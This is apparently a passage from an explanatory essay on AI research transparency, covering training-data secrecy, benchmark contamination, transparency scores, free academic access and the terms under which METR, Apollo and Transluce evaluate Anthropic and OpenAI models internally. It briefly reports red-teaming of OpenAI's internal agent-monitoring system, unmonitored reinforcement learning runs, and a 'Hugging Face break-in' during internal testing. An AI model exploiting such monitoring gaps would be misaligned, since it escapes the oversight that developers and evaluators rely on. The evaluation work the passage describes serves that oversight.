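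Explaining a model's score requires information about how the model was trained. To check for contamination, a researcher has to search the training data for the test questions. To confirm that a new training method works, a researcher has to train two models that differ only in that method. This requires the code, the data and many small details, such as how the developer mixed different kinds of text. Few universities could afford to do this at the scale of a frontier model, but with a full description they could try the method on a small one.

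Outside researchers depend much less on a developer that publishes its model's weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists its past assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, with "no company involvement". It describes its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

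A study of a closed model can also go out of date without warning. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 in March and again in June whether certain numbers were prime. The first test they reported used only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% on that test, so a change in the model's usual answer could look like a collapse in ability. When they added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, and a score of 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Outsiders couldn't inspect the model to find out what caused this smaller but still large drop.

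Retiring a model causes a worse problem, because nobody can rerun the experiments that used it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early programming model that shares its name with the company's current coding tool. About 100 research papers had used the model. After researchers protested, OpenAI voluntarily kept it available to them.

Developers now sell date-stamped versions of many models, so a researcher can specify which one a study used. Others can then rerun the study on that version until the company retires it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise to let researchers run them.

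### How companies came to publish less

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report still made scientific claims, including that OpenAI had predicted an aspect of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This claim matters to anyone trying to forecast AI progress, but outsiders couldn't test it without the missing details.

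Even a leading journal may accept such omissions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal's policy normally requires authors to share it. Researchers could use the model only through a website with a daily limit, and more than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights. Several groups had already begun building similar models from the description in the paper, so a detailed method is valuable even without the code.

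In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. This delay matters more in AI than in most sciences because the model a paper describes may be obsolete by the time anyone can try to repeat the work.

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and in September Nature published a paper about R1 that eight specialists had reviewed. The reviewers asked for more information about the training data and safety, and Nature published their comments with the paper. They also asked whether R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't deliberately trained R1's reasoning on them, but that pages it had collected from the web might contain some. DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so no one outside the company could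 confirm this.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures these differences. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its collaborators score each company on 100 questions about its data, computing, testing and effects on users. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so greater secrecy does not explain the whole drop.

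| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

DeepSeek publishes its weights but scored slightly lower than OpenAI because the index covers much more than weights. IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the strongest model.

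A company can also answer a question without disclosing much. OpenAI wrote that it had trained its o3 model on public information, data from partners, and material from users and its own trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer a score of 0 for explaining how the company acquired its data. Anthropic was more specific. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it said that its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and doesn't access pages that require a login. Website owners can learn from this how Anthropic collects their work, but a researcher couldn't use it to find out whether a particular test question was in the training data.

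### Problems that no model has seen

Outsiders can avoid contamination without seeing the training data if they write new questions. Eleven mathematicians tried this with First Proof, a test they published on 5 February 2026. It consisted of ten lemmas, which are small theorems that help prove larger ones, from their own unpublished research. They kept the solutions encrypted for just over a week and prohibited human mathematical help. FrontierMath's problems were also unpublished, but OpenAI had access to most of them.

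Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the test's organisers tried the problems on AI models, the models gave a confident proof for every one, but only two proofs were correct. One of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. A third problem was also contaminated, because a sketch of its solution had once been on Martin Hairer's website, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps. Part of an answer may therefore already be public even when mathematicians try to keep the problem secret.

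OpenAI spent the week working on the First Proof problems, using its newest internal models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, although other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. The organisers had ensured that the questions were new, but they couldn't observe the work inside the company or tell how much of it the experts had done.

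First Proof also had too few problems to measure ability precisely. Two correct answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true success rate. And the organisers can use each set of problems only once, because the solutions become public.

Scientific American concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Eight months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The February test results were accurate for the models of the time but a poor guide to the rest of the year. The test's design stays useful for longer than its results. The organisers planned a second round with tighter controls, and they could rule out hidden human help by running the models themselves or watching the company run them.

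### Free models for academics

Companies also give researchers access to their products. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI started offering free use of its best public models to 10,000 academics, and it plans to reach 100,000 through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes this as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. Applicants must work at a selected university with high research activity, and each can invite up to four colleagues. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on their data, which should matter to researchers who followed the Navier–Stokes dispute.

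The offer helps scientists use AI and removes the cost of testing a public model. But it provides the same products that customers buy, without the weights or training data, so it doesn't help anyone find out why a model behaves as it does.

The programme may also make researchers dependent on OpenAI. A research group that spends two years building its methods around one company's tools will find it hard to switch if the company starts charging or retires the model. Young researchers may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding if they think it could cost them their access. Researchers at small teaching colleges don't qualify, so the programme may widen the gap between them and their colleagues at large universities.

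Some evidence suggests that free access doesn't stop researchers from criticizing AI companies. The Institute for Advanced Study, one of the first institutions to get free access, hosts AGMAI, which asked AI companies in September to stop testing advanced problems on private models. But AGMAI's members are famous and secure in their jobs, so their willingness to criticize doesn't show that a doctoral student would feel equally free to do so. If companies gave the money to an independent fund, researchers could spend it on any company's models, and no company could punish a critic by withdrawing it.

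### Evaluators inside the companies

Free access covers only models that a company has released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider who only sends questions to a model can't find out whether anyone is monitoring it.

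Companies had given outsiders more limited access before. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

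Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes its terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, published their own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively.

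| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR employees | Staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| What they may see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment |
| How long they stay | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
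| Who can redact | Anthropic, within set categories that it interprets itself | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can stop or delay publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take no fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace |

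OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the one Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

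Apollo also can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But an employee might be the only source for a serious problem, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo would then be allowed to report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

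Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful as a public check than the work of the other three.

Narrow access can still lead to improvements. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this gap by using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

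### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much evaluators can learn with much broader access, and how little of it they may be allowed to publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

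Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left out how uncertain the company was, which outsiders couldn't have known without access to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

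Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of researchers would be most useful for evaluating this kind of evidence.

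Embedded evaluation is not replication, in which anyone with the skill and equipment can repeat the work and disagree with the result. With an embedded evaluator, the public no longer has to rely only on the company's word, but it has to trust the evaluator.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve very much trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

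He is right that METR lacks authority. It can report that Anthropic has crossed a threshold but, unlike a regulator, it can't stop a release. The concern about friendships is also reasonable, but METR's published findings are evidence against the idea that it has been protecting Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR published the November findings about the early warning threshold while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

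The terms have also improved. Until recently, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed about their own in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the company's report. Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up the veto and METR saw much more, but METR could publish a smaller share of its evidence.

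Money is another possible source of influence. METR and Transluce avoid it by refusing payment, so they need other funding for salaries. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could pay for many more evaluators than METR can employ. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a report that frightens customers. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

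### Which secrets protect whom?

Developers defend secrecy by pointing to misuse, security and competition. Anthropic, for instance, says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons don't apply equally to every restriction.

The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, but a poor reason to hide a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those details wouldn't help a criminal who can't afford to build a model, and would mainly help rivals. Most of the secrecy about training data is also due to competition and to copyright lawsuits, which a full list of sources would make easier to bring.

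An evaluator who discovers how to defeat a model's safeguards shouldn't publish the method immediately, because a delay for repairs can protect people. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Software researchers already set fixed deadlines for such repairs, as Anthropic does when it gives maintainers 90 days. A deadline would also stop a company from using repairs as an excuse to bury a finding.

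Some test questions have to stay secret to avoid contamination, but a company can still give them to an independent evaluator, who can confirm the score without publishing the questions. This would be an easy way to check the in-house safety tests reported in launch posts.

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is mainly competitive, but the company can also defend it on safety grounds, because Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down and a guide to faster AI research would speed it up. The argument is coherent but very convenient for Anthropic, since it would justify hiding almost anything that gives the company an advantage. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the redacted evidence without passing it to rivals, then say whether it agrees with METR.

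The hardest restriction to defend is OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, and OpenAI could still redact details that would help attackers. The ban does keep rivals from learning what OpenAI is about to release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power over the company. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, and under these terms Transluce couldn't publish a warning about an internal model.
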